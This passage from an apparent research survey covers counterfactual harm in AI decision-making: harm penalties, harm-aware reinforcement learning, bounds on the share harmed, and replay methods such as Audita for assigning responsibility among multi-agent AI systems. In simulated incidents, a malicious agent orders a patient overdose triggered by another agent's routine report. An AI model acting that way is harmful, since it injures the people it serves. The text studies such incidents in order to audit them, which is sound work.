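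This argument also applies to human feedback. Reviewers could teach a system to avoid treatment 2 by penalising deaths after it more heavily than deaths after treatment 1. This works as long as only treatment 2 kills patients who would have lived. But suppose the disease changes, so that treatment 2 fails only patients who would have died anyway, while treatment 1 starts to kill some who would have survived. If both treatments still save 80% of patients, the learned penalty steers the system towards treatment 1, which is now more harmful.

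The theorems have a narrow scope. An agent that maximises the person's expected utility can take a strictly harmful action only when two actions tie exactly, since otherwise no alternative would have as much utility. Theorem 3 is therefore about ties, and a rule that breaks them in favour of the less harmful action would solve the problem. Near ties are a more practical worry, because the agent may accept a lot of extra harm for a tiny gain in utility.

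Theorem 4 also needs a condition that its statement leaves out. An objective that rewards only the default action is factual, but it is never strictly harmful, because the default action causes no harm compared with itself. The proof avoids this case by comparing only actions other than the default. The theorem is therefore best read as applying to agents that sometimes have to choose between non-default actions.

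Theorem 2 does not guarantee safety either, because it assumes that the agent has the right causal model. An agent that uses the penalty but wrongly believes it is in world 1 will give treatment A and cause twice as much harm as treatment B would have.

### Choosing a dose of aripiprazole

In 2022 Richens and his co-authors illustrated the penalty with aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a model that other researchers had fitted to the results of several randomised trials. For a dose of a milligrams a day, the improvement in a patient's symptom score is

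y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε

where f is a smooth curve that rises with the dose and ε is random noise. θ₁ and θ₂ vary randomly around 0.937 and −1.156. Because the second is negative, each extra milligram helps less than the one before, and beyond some dose the average improvement falls. The default action is a dose of zero, and a patient's utility is simply y.

Without a penalty for harm, the best dose is 19.3 mg a day. With the penalty weight λ set to 100, it falls to 17.3 mg. Near the best dose, the average improvement hardly changes with the dose, but the expected harm rises steeply. A slightly lower dose halves the harm and loses only 0.2% of the improvement. Lowering the dose to about 16.3 mg cuts the harm by 90% and loses 2% of the improvement.

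These are percentages of a small expected harm. According to the paper's formula, patients on 19.3 mg improve by an average of 10.4 points and the expected harm is only about 0.005 points, so λ had to be so large to have much effect. The model also counts a patient as harmed only if their symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug, so side effects count only if they show up in the symptom score. The example shows how a penalty for harm can change a decision, but it isn't evidence about what dose to prescribe.

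### Two answers for the same treatments

Beckers and colleagues agree that treatment 1 is less harmful than treatment 2, but their figures are 0.16 and 0.2 instead of 0 and 0.1. They set the default utility at that of a cured patient, compare each treatment with all the alternatives, and use the modified Halpern-Pearl definition of causation. They also assume that the effects of the two treatments and of no treatment are independent. The calculation goes as follows:

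1. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients. The disease would have killed some of them anyway, but the treatment preempted it, as Batman's heart attack preempted the cannonball. Every one of these deaths counts, so the harm is 0.2.
2. After treatment 1, 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of patients die of the disease.
3. Treatment 2 would have cured 80% of those patients. Giving them treatment 1 instead is a but-for cause of their deaths, so the harm is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.
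4. The other 4% would have died whatever the doctor did. Treatment 1 didn't interfere with the disease, so there is nothing to hold fixed that would save them, and it did not harm them.

The figure of 0.16 depends on assuming independence. If the patients who die after treatment 1 were exactly the ones allergic to treatment 2, the harm from treatment 1 would be 0. If the two groups didn't overlap, it would be 0.2, the same as for treatment 2.

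The same method gives the harm of not treating patients. Half of untreated patients die, and 92% of those who die would have survived with at least one of the treatments, so the harm is 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.46.

| Action | Survival rate | Harm compared with no treatment (Richens and colleagues) | Harm with a cure as the default (Beckers and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0.46 |
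| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The top row shows Beckers and his co-authors' main objection. If the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody causes no harm, so leaving patients untreated would be preferable to treatment 2. They think this conflicts with both intuition and medical practice.

The objection doesn't hold as stated, because Richens and his co-authors don't minimise harm alone. Treatment 2 has a harm-penalised score of 0.8 − 0.1λ and giving no treatment scores 0.5, so their agent withholds treatment 2 only if λ is above 3. But the dosing example used λ values of 10 and 100. If treatment 2 were the only one available, an agent with a λ of 10 would withhold it, and 30 more patients in every 100 would die than if it were given.

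The natural remedy is to choose a different default. Richens and his co-authors discuss a doctor who gives no treatment when clinical guidelines call for treatment 1, and they take treatment 1 as the default. Withholding treatment then has an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the share of patients who die untreated but would have survived with treatment 1. For a passing stranger with no duty to treat the patient, the default is no treatment, so doing nothing has a harm of 0.

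This leads to a second objection, which Richens and his co-authors answer. If the default is whatever a doctor is supposed to do, then a doctor who follows the guidelines can never harm anybody, even if the standard treatment kills the patient. They reply that the default is only a baseline, and that its harm of 0 means "no harm compared with itself". Suppose the guidelines recommend treatment 2 and a patient dies of an allergic reaction to it. To find out whether the drug harmed the patient, we should compare it with no treatment. The harm is then 0.5, the probability that the patient was robust and would have lived without treatment.

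This reply works for an investigator, who can ask about several defaults and report each answer. A developer has to choose one default before training starts, and Richens and his co-authors offer no general method for choosing it. In the hospital's case two, if the default is silence, an agent gets no penalty for staying silent about a doctor's overdose, but it may get one for blocking an order that a patient turns out to need. If the default is to raise an alert, it can be penalized for silence too. The developer faces the same kind of choice as someone setting a default utility.

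### Counterexamples and computing time

Richens and his co-authors also object that the figure of 0.16 for treatment 1 comes from comparing each patient's outcome with the outcome under the treatment that would have worked best for that patient, though no doctor could have known which treatment that was. They note that people usually describe a drug that works less well than another as less effective, and call it harmful only if it leaves patients worse off than no treatment would. Studies of a drug's harms likewise tend to compare it with a placebo or a control group.

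There is another reason to prefer their explanation of why doctors favour treatment 1. On the account of Beckers and his co-authors, 16% of patients die under each treatment whom the other would have saved. The difference between 0.16 and 0.2 comes entirely from the 4% whom nothing could have saved, and whom treatment 2 kills before the disease does. It seems more likely that doctors are thinking of the 10% who would have recovered without treatment.

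In one of their counterexamples, a soldier is drowning in a river, and his officer has a duty to rescue him if possible. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and a second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The definition that Beckers and his co-authors use lets us hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire and imagine a rescue. The soldier then survives, so by this definition the officer harmed him. If we hold nothing fixed, the soldier dies anyway, so the counterfactual harm compared with a rescue is 0.

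The default-utility definition gives the wrong answer here. The stricter version doesn't help. Its extra condition, H3, requires only that the soldier would have been no worse off with a rescue, which is true because he would have died either way. But the step that causes this error also gives the right answer about Batman's heart attack. Counterfactual harm has the reverse problem. In case one, the agent's overdose has a harm of 0 compared with placing no order if a doctor's identical order would have injured the patient anyway. Richens and his co-authors handle such cases by measuring harm only along selected causal paths.

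Their last complaint is that the rival definition requires a computational search that rules out models like the one for aripiprazole, in which both the dose and the outcome are continuous. Beckers and his co-authors suspect that symmetries will shorten the search even in models with many variables.

The complaint is too strong for the dosing model. That model has one action and one outcome, so there is nothing else to hold fixed, and a computer could approximate the answer by trying doses at small intervals for many simulated patients. Richens and colleagues also show that the two approaches are close in such simple cases. To get the other approach's result, one can calculate counterfactual harm for every possible default action, take the largest value, and ignore it if the person's utility is at or above the default utility. The search becomes a serious obstacle in larger models, where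 a learning system would have to repeat it for every action it considers.

### Harm over a sequence of decisions

The treatment, investment and dose examples each involve a single decision. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, May 2026) extends a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to make a series of decisions that earn a high total reward.

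In the opening example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient would have done better on medication. Surgery first and medication second lowers the total to 29 and the share of harmful decisions to a quarter.

Two measures compare an action a with a reference action a′. The harm rate is the probability, for people in state x, that a leads to a worse outcome than a′ would have. The harm value is the average loss among people in that state, with the loss set to zero for anyone who is not worse off. If utility equals the outcome, the harm value is the expected counterfactual harm defined by Richens and his co-authors, with a′ as the default action. The reference can also be a policy, such as a hospital's current practice.

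The main version of the method penalises the harm rate, and works from existing records:

1. Estimate the average outcome r and its standard deviation σ for each action in each state.
2. Use these to estimate the harm rate of every recorded action.
3. Subtract β times the harm rate from every recorded outcome, where β plays the role of λ.
4. Run an ordinary learning algorithm on the adjusted records. The authors use fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly improves its prediction of the long-run total that each action will lead to, and then picks the action with the highest prediction.

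Because only the data change, developers can combine this penalty with other algorithms that learn from records.

Step 2 requires an assumption about how a person's outcomes under the two actions are related, since nobody experiences both. Li and colleagues assume that the two outcomes follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, which gives

harm rate = Φ((r(x, a′) − r(x, a)) / s), where s² = σ(x, a)² + σ(x, a′)² − 2ρσ(x, a)σ(x, a′)

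and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a drug has an average outcome of 6, the reference has an average of 5, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The harm rate is 24% if ρ is 0 and 16% if ρ is 0.5. As ρ approaches 1, it falls to 0. The records can't show which value of ρ is right, so the authors recommend trying several.

They also prove a limit on how much more harm the learned policy causes than the best policy for the penalised objective. The limit shrinks as the data and the estimates of harm improve, provided that the best action is rarely almost tied with another. It does not guarantee safety, because the best penalised policy may itself cause a lot of harm if β is low. The proof also assumes a linear model of long-run outcomes, but the experiments used a small neural network.

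The authors tested the method in two simulated environments, each with a choice between two actions. These are the results for 1,000 simulated people over 20 steps, averaged over 100 runs:

| Environment | Policy | Outcome | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ignores harm | 2.304 | 0.126 |
| Linear | β = 0.1 | 2.264 | 0.070 |
| Linear | β = 0.5 | 1.712 | 0.043 |
| Linear | β = 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.043 |
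| Non-linear | ignores harm | 3.780 | 0.096 |
| Non-linear | β = 0.6 | 3.741 | 0.067 |
| Non-linear | β = 0.9 | 3.380 | 0.035 |

In the linear environment, a small penalty cuts harm by 44% and the outcome by less than 2%. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 leaves harm unchanged and lowers the outcome below the 1.548 that random choices achieve. A developer who sets β high as a precaution could therefore get a policy that gives people worse outcomes and is no less harmful.

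The other test used records of 8,916 HIV patients over 60 months, with four drug combinations, one of which was the reference. The paper describes this as a real-world application, but the patients are synthetic. The policy that ignored harm had an average outcome of 6.063 and a harm rate of 0.268. With ρ at 0 and β at 7, the harm rate was 76% lower, at 0.065, and the average outcome was 16% lower, at 5.095. The treatment choices in the records did worse than both policies, with an average outcome of 3.345 and a harm rate of 0.383.

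The paper concludes that its method makes treatment much safer "without compromising primary therapeutic effectiveness", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% loss in the outcome. A milder setting, with ρ at 1 and β at 3, gives a better trade-off, reducing harm by about half and the outcome by 6%.

Their check on ρ is also weaker than it looks. They repeated the analysis with ρ at 0, 0.5 and 1. The formula gives different harm rates for different values of ρ, but the policy that ignored harm had a rate of exactly 0.268 each time. They seem to have varied ρ when training the policies but not when evaluating them. The results therefore show that the method still reduces estimated harm when ρ changes, but they don't show how uncertain the estimates are.

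The harm rate has two further drawbacks as a training penalty. It counts a trivial loss the same as a death, so a system could lower its harm rate by choosing actions that harm fewer people more severely. Penalising the harm value instead, which has also been proposed, avoids this problem. The second drawback is that both measures compare only the immediate outcomes at each step. They count a drug as harmful if it makes patients feel worse for a month and then prolongs their lives, and they miss the harm from a drug that helps this month but damages the liver over several years.

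## Estimating harm from data and the case against counterfactual harm

Li and colleagues could calculate a harm rate only by assuming a value for ρ, the correlation between a person's outcomes under two treatments. Even a perfect randomised trial would not have supplied this value, because each patient either gets the treatment or goes without it. As in Ted's asbestos case, populations that differ in how many people are harmed can produce exactly the same data, so statisticians say the share of people harmed is not identifiable.

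### Bounds on the share harmed

If the only outcomes are survival and death, every patient belongs to one of four types:

| Type | Without treatment | With treatment | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | survives | survives | s |
| Saved | dies | survives | b |
| Harmed | survives | dies | h |
| Doomed | dies | dies | d |

Write p₀ for the survival rate without treatment and p₁ for the rate with it. Then p₀ = s + h and p₁ = s + b, so b − h = p₁ − p₀. The trial gives the difference between benefit and harm but neither figure by itself. It does limit h, for three reasons:

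1. Harmed patients would all survive without treatment, so h can't exceed p₀.
2. They would all die with treatment, so h can't exceed 1 − p₁.
3. Since h = b + p₀ − p₁ and b can't be negative, h is at least p₀ − p₁.

Together these give

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ h ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

In the earlier example, two treatments for a disease each raise survival from 50% to 80%. Trials of the two would look identical and would establish only that h lies between 0 and 0.2 for each. The exact values of 0 and 0.1 were available only because the example specified how each patient would respond.

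Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls h the "fraction negatively affected" and illustrates it with a test of two versions of a website. If half of the users shown each version click, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have gained one half of the users and lost the other. So a change with no average effect can still harm people. Kallus proved that data determine the fraction exactly only in degenerate cases, where people who look alike in the data all have the same outcome under at least one of the options.

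### What narrows the bounds

Information about patients can help. Suppose the disease has two equally common variants, with these invented survival rates:

| Patients | Survive untreated | Survive treated | Bounds on share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Variant B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Everybody | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

The overall rates are the same as before, but averaging the bounds for the two variants raises the lower limit from 0 to 0.1. This means that at least one in ten of all patients would die with the treatment but live without it. Kallus proved that no method can get tighter bounds from the same data without further assumptions.

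If doctors treat only variant B, 90% of all patients survive, and the share harmed is between 0 and 5%. The lower limit is always 0 when each group gets the option with the better average outcome, so data can never prove that such a policy harms anybody and can rarely rule it out.

Combining a trial with records of patients' own choices narrows the bounds in the same way. Suppose nobody knows about the variants, but half of all patients choose the treatment when they are free to decide. Of those who choose it, 70% survive. Of those who decline it, 10% survive. The trial supplies the missing rates:

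- Overall survival without treatment is 0.5, so those who choose treatment would have survived without it at a rate of 0.9, because (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5.
- Overall survival with treatment is 0.8, so those who decline would have survived with it at a rate of 0.9, because (0.7 + 0.9)/2 = 0.8.

These figures are the same as those in the table, with the patient's choice in place of the variant, so h is again between 0.1 and 0.2. Tian and Pearl's example of a lawsuit over a drug death uses the same kind of reasoning. This reasoning requires the people in the trial to resemble the people in the records.

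The other way to narrow the bounds is to make assumptions about individuals. Monotonicity here means that treatment makes nobody worse off, so assuming it sets h, the quantity being estimated, to 0. Data can refute monotonicity, as the results for variant A do, but can't confirm it. A weaker assumption is that patients who would do well without treatment are at least as likely as others to do well with it. The share harmed in each group is then at most p₀(1 − p₁), which lowers the overall upper limit from 0.2 to 0.14.

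Sawant and Stensrud (2025) object in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* that no experiment can test such assumptions, because these assumptions concern how one person's outcomes in two different worlds are related. Sawant and Stensrud also expect information about patients to help less when the outcome is continuous, such as blood pressure, than when it is whether the patient lives or dies.

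### The dispute over precision medicine

In 2023 Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl argued that doctors should consider how likely a treatment is to help a particular patient and how likely it is to harm them. They took "first do no harm" to mean that harm should count for more than benefit. They gave no explicit rule, but Beckers and colleagues describe what they seem to have in mind as

treat if b > (1 + λ)h, where λ is zero or more.

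The statisticians Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". They defend standard decision theory, which here means treating whenever survival is higher with treatment. Because b − h = p₁ − p₀, this is the same rule with λ set to 0. In the simplest case, the two sides disagree only about whether λ should be above zero.

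The best argument for a positive λ comes from the two treatments with equal survival rates. The standard rule ranks them equally, although one kills people who would otherwise have lived and the other doesn't. Dawid and Senn reject the premise that we should care about an outcome that never happens and that nobody can observe. A patient choosing between the treatments faces a 20% chance of death with either, and may reasonably ask why it matters what would have happened otherwise.

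Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) argue in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* that if harm is weighted more heavily than benefit, more people will generally die. This is the strongest objection to such weighting. Suppose a treatment raises survival from 50% to 60% by saving 25 patients in every 100 and killing 15. With λ at 1, the rule counts harm twice and forbids the treatment, because 25 is less than 30. As a result, 10 more patients in every 100 die than if the treatment were allowed.

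Supporters of the rule can reply that this is a consequence of refusing to kill some patients to save others, and that medicine and law distinguish killing from failing to save. Sarvet and Stensrud dispute that medical ethics and legal practice naturally favour the counterfactual approach. The reply is also more persuasive when two treatments save equally many people, since choosing the less harmful one then leads to no additional deaths, than when survival differs greatly. When survival does differ, anyone who sets λ above zero should be able to say how many additional deaths they would accept.

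The rule is also hard to apply. Replacing b with h + p₁ − p₀ turns it into "treat if h < (p₁ − p₀)/λ". In this example the threshold is 0.1, but the trial shows only that h is between 0 and 0.4, so doctors wouldn't know whether to treat even with unlimited trial data. Sometimes the bounds are enough to decide. When treatment raises survival from 50% to 80%, h can't exceed 0.2, so the rule favours treatment for any λ below 1.5.

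Sarvet and Stensrud call their alternative interventionist because it uses only what would happen if everybody received a given treatment. It can still partly account for harm, since utility may depend on the treatment as well as the outcome, so a death after surgery could count as worse than a death after no treatment. Richens and his co-authors could answer with their theorem about factual objectives, but an agent with a harm penalty would also need other information to distinguish worlds that produce identical records.

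That information might come from a test that identifies patients who are allergic to a drug. Doctors could then withhold the drug from those patients, and both approaches would lead to the same decision. The harm penalty makes a difference when research on how the drug works shows how many patients are allergic but not which ones.

Beckers and colleagues side with neither camp. They think their objections to Richens and colleagues' account also apply to Mueller and Pearl's. They also note that both camps consider harm to one individual at a time, whereas health policy usually concerns groups.

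### Three treatments that rank in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud's main objection concerns choices among more than two treatments. They imagine patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease, and rank six outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best):

| Treatment | Outcomes, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die within a year (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
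| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

Strong antibiotics leave a patient worse off than no treatment only if the patient would have kept latent tuberculosis but instead develops the extensively resistant form. Let q be the share of patients who would die untreated and would develop that form on strong antibiotics. Half of all patients develop it, so the share harmed is 1/2 − q. Since only 1/6 die untreated, q is between 0 and 1/6, and the share harmed is between 1/3 and 1/2. The same method gives the other rows:

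| Change of treatment | Share better off | Share worse off |
|---|---|---|
| None to strong | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Strong to weak | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Weak to none | 2/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 1/3 |

A hospital that changes treatment whenever at least as many patients gain as lose would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment. The bounds allow ties in the first two rows, but only if the patients who do best under one treatment would do worst under the other. Sawant and Stensrud adapted the example from work on dice that beat one another in a circle.

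The circle arises because the rule counts people and ignores how much each one gains or loses. Avoiding death counts the same as avoiding side effects. Expected utility can't produce a circle, because it gives each treatment a single number, but the ranking then depends on the utilities. Sawant and Stensrud tried three sets:

| Utilities of outcomes 1 to 6 | None | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
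| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.17 | 6 | 5 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.67 | 5 | 5.83 |

The second and third sets of utilities give opposite rankings, although both respect the order of the outcomes. Every possible ranking of the three treatments follows from some choice of utilities. The interventionist approach therefore replaces an unobservable quantity with a value judgement, which doctors and patients can at least discuss openly.

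Fixing a default also breaks the circle, but the best-ranked treatment then depends on which default is chosen. The next table shows the share of patients who would be better off than under the default minus the share who would be worse off, assuming that a patient's outcomes under different treatments are independent.

| Default | None | Strong | Weak | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.17 | −0.39 | strong |
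| Strong | −0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | weak |
| Weak | 0.39 | −0.17 | 0 | none |

Each default makes the next treatment in the circle preferable. If the hospital uses its current standard treatment as the default and updates the default after every change, it will again switch from one treatment to the next around the circle.

Giving harm more weight than benefit can also stop the circle. If each patient who loses counts more than twice as much as each one who gains, the hospital never moves from no treatment to strong antibiotics. However, it never moves in the other direction either, so it keeps whichever of the two it started with.

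The harm penalty that Richens and his co-authors proposed handles the example better. The penalty can only lower a new treatment's score, so a hospital that takes its current treatment as the default switches only if the new one has higher expected utility. Expected utility rises with each switch, so a series of switches can't lead back to the original treatment. Sawant and Stensrud conclude that counterfactual harm is inadequate for decisions with more than two possible outcomes. Their example supports this for rules that count only the people harmed, but not for every rule that uses counterfactual harm.

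Beckers and his co-authors recommend comparing all the treatments at once and measuring harm with a default utility d. In the tuberculosis example, the harm to a patient is the gap in utility between the actual outcome and the best outcome any treatment would have given that patient, with utilities above d counted as d. That best outcome doesn't depend on which treatment the patient receives, so the treatment with the least expected harm is the one with the highest average utility after this cap.

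With the ranks as utilities and the default utility d set to 6, all three treatments have an average utility of 3.5. With d set to 4, the utility of latent tuberculosis, the average utilities capped at d are 3.5 for no treatment, 3 for strong antibiotics and 3.17 for weak ones, so no treatment is the least harmful. The ranking has no cycle, and a trial provides all the data needed to produce it. In models this simple, the default-utility account therefore ranks treatments just as an interventionist with capped utilities would.

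The two approaches differ again in cases of preemption, where the full definition counts patients as harmed if a treatment kills them before the disease would have. Comparing all the options at once also works less well if one only counts the people left worse off. Under the independence assumption, strong antibiotics leave 58% of patients worse off than their best option would, and weak ones leave 76%. Removing the option of not treating changes these figures to 58% and 42%, which reverses the ranking of the two antibiotics.

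Transitivity, which rules out such circles, is an axiom of expected utility theory. Basing decisions on counterfactuals requires a comparable foundation, which is the subject of *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026).

### What an agent's behaviour reveals about future harm

An investigator or regulator might watch an AI agent's behaviour to predict what harm it will cause. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much this can reveal. They assume that the agent acts as if it has an internal causal model and chooses whatever the model predicts will have the best results. They also assume it is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer watches it.

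In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called standard and new. It then moves to a group of patients whose blood pressure a second drug has set to one particular value. Two internal models fit everything the observer has seen but disagree about these patients:

| Internal model | Predicted success, standard | Predicted success, new | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
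| First | 0.2 | 0.8 | new |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.4 | standard |

The observer can't tell which model the agent uses. From the data, the observer can infer only that the agent expects the new treatment's success rate to be between 0.4 lower and 0.8 higher than the standard treatment's, so the observer can't rule out either choice. If the agent's beliefs about the original environment may also be slightly wrong, the range widens to between 0.55 lower and 0.88 higher.

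Bellot et al. give an exact condition for when an observer can use an agent's past behaviour to rule out a decision after a known intervention. Observing the agent in several environments makes it easier to rule out decisions. If the observer knows that the environment has changed but not how, they cannot rule out any decision from past behaviour.

They also consider how much harm the agent believes it causes, compared with a default decision. If outcomes are either good or bad, the limits on this believed harm should be the same as those a trial gives for h, where p₀ is the success rate of the default decision and p₁ is that of the agent's decision. The formula printed in the paper instead gives limits for the share of people who do well under both decisions. If both decisions always led to good outcomes, the formula would put the believed harm at 1, although neither decision could harm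 anybody.

In the original environment of the medical example, the standard treatment works for 40% of patients and the new one for 60%. Under the corrected limits, the harm that the agent believes the new treatment causes is between 0 and 0.4. It is 0.2 in both internal models, but the observer can't know that. The range applies only to the environment where the observer watched the agent, not to new ones. Inspecting the agent's internal model might reveal more, and Bellot and his co-authors present their results as a reason to study such models.

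### Estimating the effect of a new version without a new trial

Suppose a hospital tests its order-checking agent in a randomised trial and the vendor then retrains it. Running another trial for every update would be impractical. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, use the earlier trial to set limits on the average outcome with the new version. They make four main assumptions:

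- A correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome for a person than a wrong one would have.
- People trust a more accurate system more, which improves outcomes when it is right and worsens them when it is wrong.
- When the system makes a neutral prediction, such as raising no alert, its general accuracy doesn't affect the outcome.
- Outcomes lie between a known minimum and maximum.

The method also works best if somebody eventually establishes the correct prediction for every case, and it assumes that the system's prediction doesn't affect which prediction is correct. Trial data can contradict the main assumptions but can't prove them. The first of these would fail if, for example, a correct overdose alert annoyed a doctor, who then insisted on the order because of it.

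The method calculates the lower limit from the results of a tested system that made the same prediction and was no more accurate. If there is no such system and the new version is right, the method uses the results of systems that were wrong. If neither is available, it assumes the worst possible outcome.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on a simulation based on an experiment in which American judges saw risk scores before deciding on bail. The outcome is a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when defendants appear in court and slightly lower when bail is required.

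| New system | Bounds | True value | Width | Width with an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scores, more alerts | 0.430 to 0.761 | 0.726 | 0.331 | 0.704 |
| New scores | 0.616 to 0.737 | 0.728 | 0.121 | 0.362 |
| Few alerts, no earlier trial of any system | 0.624 to 0.764 | 0.696 | 0.140 | 0.281 |
| Many alerts, no earlier trial of any system | 0.349 to 0.803 | 0.695 | 0.454 | 0.802 |

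The bounds contained the true value each time and were at most about half as wide as the earlier method's. They were widest for systems that raised many alerts where no tested system had raised any. But the judges' reactions were simulated so that alerts from more precise systems made the judges more likely to require bail. The results therefore don't show that real judges or doctors would meet the assumptions. The bounds also apply only to the average outcome, so a new version that improves the average could still harm some of the people whose cases the old version handled correctly.

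## Tracing responsibility among several AI agents

Suppose the hospital divides the work among three AI agents. An ordering agent writes prescriptions, a checking agent approves them, and a dispensing agent releases the drugs. The ordering agent prescribes ten times the intended dose, the other two let it through, and the patient is injured. To find out which agents caused the injury, an investigator may be able to rerun them with one thing changed.

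The alternative, reading the log and judging which agent went wrong, works poorly. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) cites results from Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by groups of language-model agents. The best methods using a language model to read the log named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

### Replaying the incident

A replay turns the causation test into an experiment:

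1. Record everything the agents did in the run that ended in harm.
2. Define the harmful outcome so that a program can check for it, such as "the dispensed dose exceeds the maximum".
3. Restore the system to its state just before one agent's action or message, and replace that action or message with another.
4. Let the agents continue from there. Then repeat the run with some of the other events held at their actual values.
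5. If the harm disappears, check that no smaller change would have been enough, and calculate the degree of responsibility.

*CausalFlow* (2026) uses the basic version, which replaces one step and reruns all the later ones. But rerunning the later steps can change the outcome by itself, because language models often give different outputs for the same input. *ReplayRCA* (2026) therefore adds a placebo, which keeps the agent's original action and reruns the later steps. If the patient is injured in 8 of 10 placebo runs and in 1 of 10 runs with the dose corrected, the correction lowered the injury rate by 0.7. Without the placebo, an investigator would compare the corrected runs with the original run, in which the patient was injured, and overestimate the reduction as 0.9.

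Many researchers look for a single root cause. *ReCast* (2026) follows Who&When in defining it as the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure. In the hospital example, that step would be the ordering agent's prescription. The method would overlook the checking agent, although its rejection of the prescription would also have prevented the injury. If two agents had independently ordered the same overdose, correcting either order alone would not have prevented the injury, so the method would find no cause.

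### Choosing the replacement action

The result also depends on what the investigator substitutes for the original action. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) draws a new action from the same agent and measures how much the outcomes shift. Suppose the ordering agent would write the overdose in 9 runs out of 10. Drawing a new action lowers the injury rate only from 100% to 90%, so the prescription looks almost harmless. Substituting the correct dose lowers the rate to 0. Drawing from the same agent measures how much the injury depended on chance in this run, so it understates the responsibility of an agent that usually makes the same error.

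A third option is to remove the prescription, though this leaves the patient untreated. If the purpose is to judge the agent against its duties, the natural replacement is what an agent that met those duties would have done.

### What the log must contain

A replay counts as a counterfactual only if nothing differs from the original run except the chosen change and its consequences. This condition can fail even when an agent sees the same screen in both runs, because a database behind the screen may have changed. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) therefore separates the question of which reconstructed situations are fit for analysis from the question of who was at fault.

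The table combines requirements from Du and Chen with those that Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, set out for forensic investigations.

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Every model call, tool call, message, memory write and delegation | restoring the state before a step |
| Model version, random seed and sampling settings | running the same agent again |
| Every response from a tool | giving the agents the same environment without real side effects |
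| The earlier messages that each message relied on | finding the path from a message to the harm |
| The intended effect of each command, and whether it occurred | excluding commands that never took effect |
| The duties in force | noticing messages that nobody sent |
| A running number for each channel | revealing deleted entries |

Du and Chen say that standard logs for AI agents lack the messages an agent relied on, the effects it intended, and the identifiers for seeds and models. If a changed run leads an agent to query a record that nobody opened in the original run, the recorded tool responses won't include an answer, so the investigator needs a working copy of the database or a simulator.

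An agent's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence. Sardianos and colleagues keep such explanations in the record but don't use them to establish a causal link.

### Audita's gate, grades and duties

Du and Chen's program, Audita, runs the whole procedure on a record in which every message has a digital signature. It first applies what they call a production gate, which keeps a message only if its intended effect occurred and contributed to the harm. For example, if the pharmacy cancelled a doctor's order as a duplicate, the gate removes that order before any counterfactual calculation.

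The program then applies the modified Halpern-Pearl definition to the remaining messages and grades each cause as 1/(|X| + |W|), the newer of the two responsibility formulas. A participant with several messages gets the highest of their grades. Finally, the program replays the incident without each proposed cause and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a preset margin.

An ordinary log doesn't record messages that were never sent, so Audita keeps a register of duties and creates a variable for every required message that is missing. In one of Du and Chen's examples, a sensor detects a person near a robot, a supervisor should send a halt command within a set time, and no command arrives. The accident requires both the robot's movement and the missing halt, so each has degree 1, but only the supervisor breached a duty. This is the same AND equation as in case two of the hospital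 example. Bystanders with no duty to send a halt never get a variable, so the register rules them out as causes, as a normality ordering did for the strangers who could have watered the flowers.

Audita reports duty, breach, causation and harm separately, because an innocent agent can be a cause of harm. Suppose a malicious agent orders an overdose only if the stock agent has posted its routine report. The report is then a but-for cause of the injury. Du and Chen ran attacks like this in 600 simulated incidents. The innocent agent's degree of causal responsibility rose to 1 every time, but Audita never found it culpable, because that agent had breached no duty.

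### How well Audita performed

In one set of experiments, Du and Chen deliberately introduced faults into a system of language models that worked together on school mathematics problems. The system had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier. In 138 of the 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were joint causes, so a method that identifies only one cause would have missed at least one of them.

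For the other set, they built CulpaBench, a benchmark of simulated robot accidents based on 42 public accident records. The table shows the distance between reported and true responsibility, where 0 is a perfect score.

| Method | Mathematics problems | Robot accidents |
|---|---|---|
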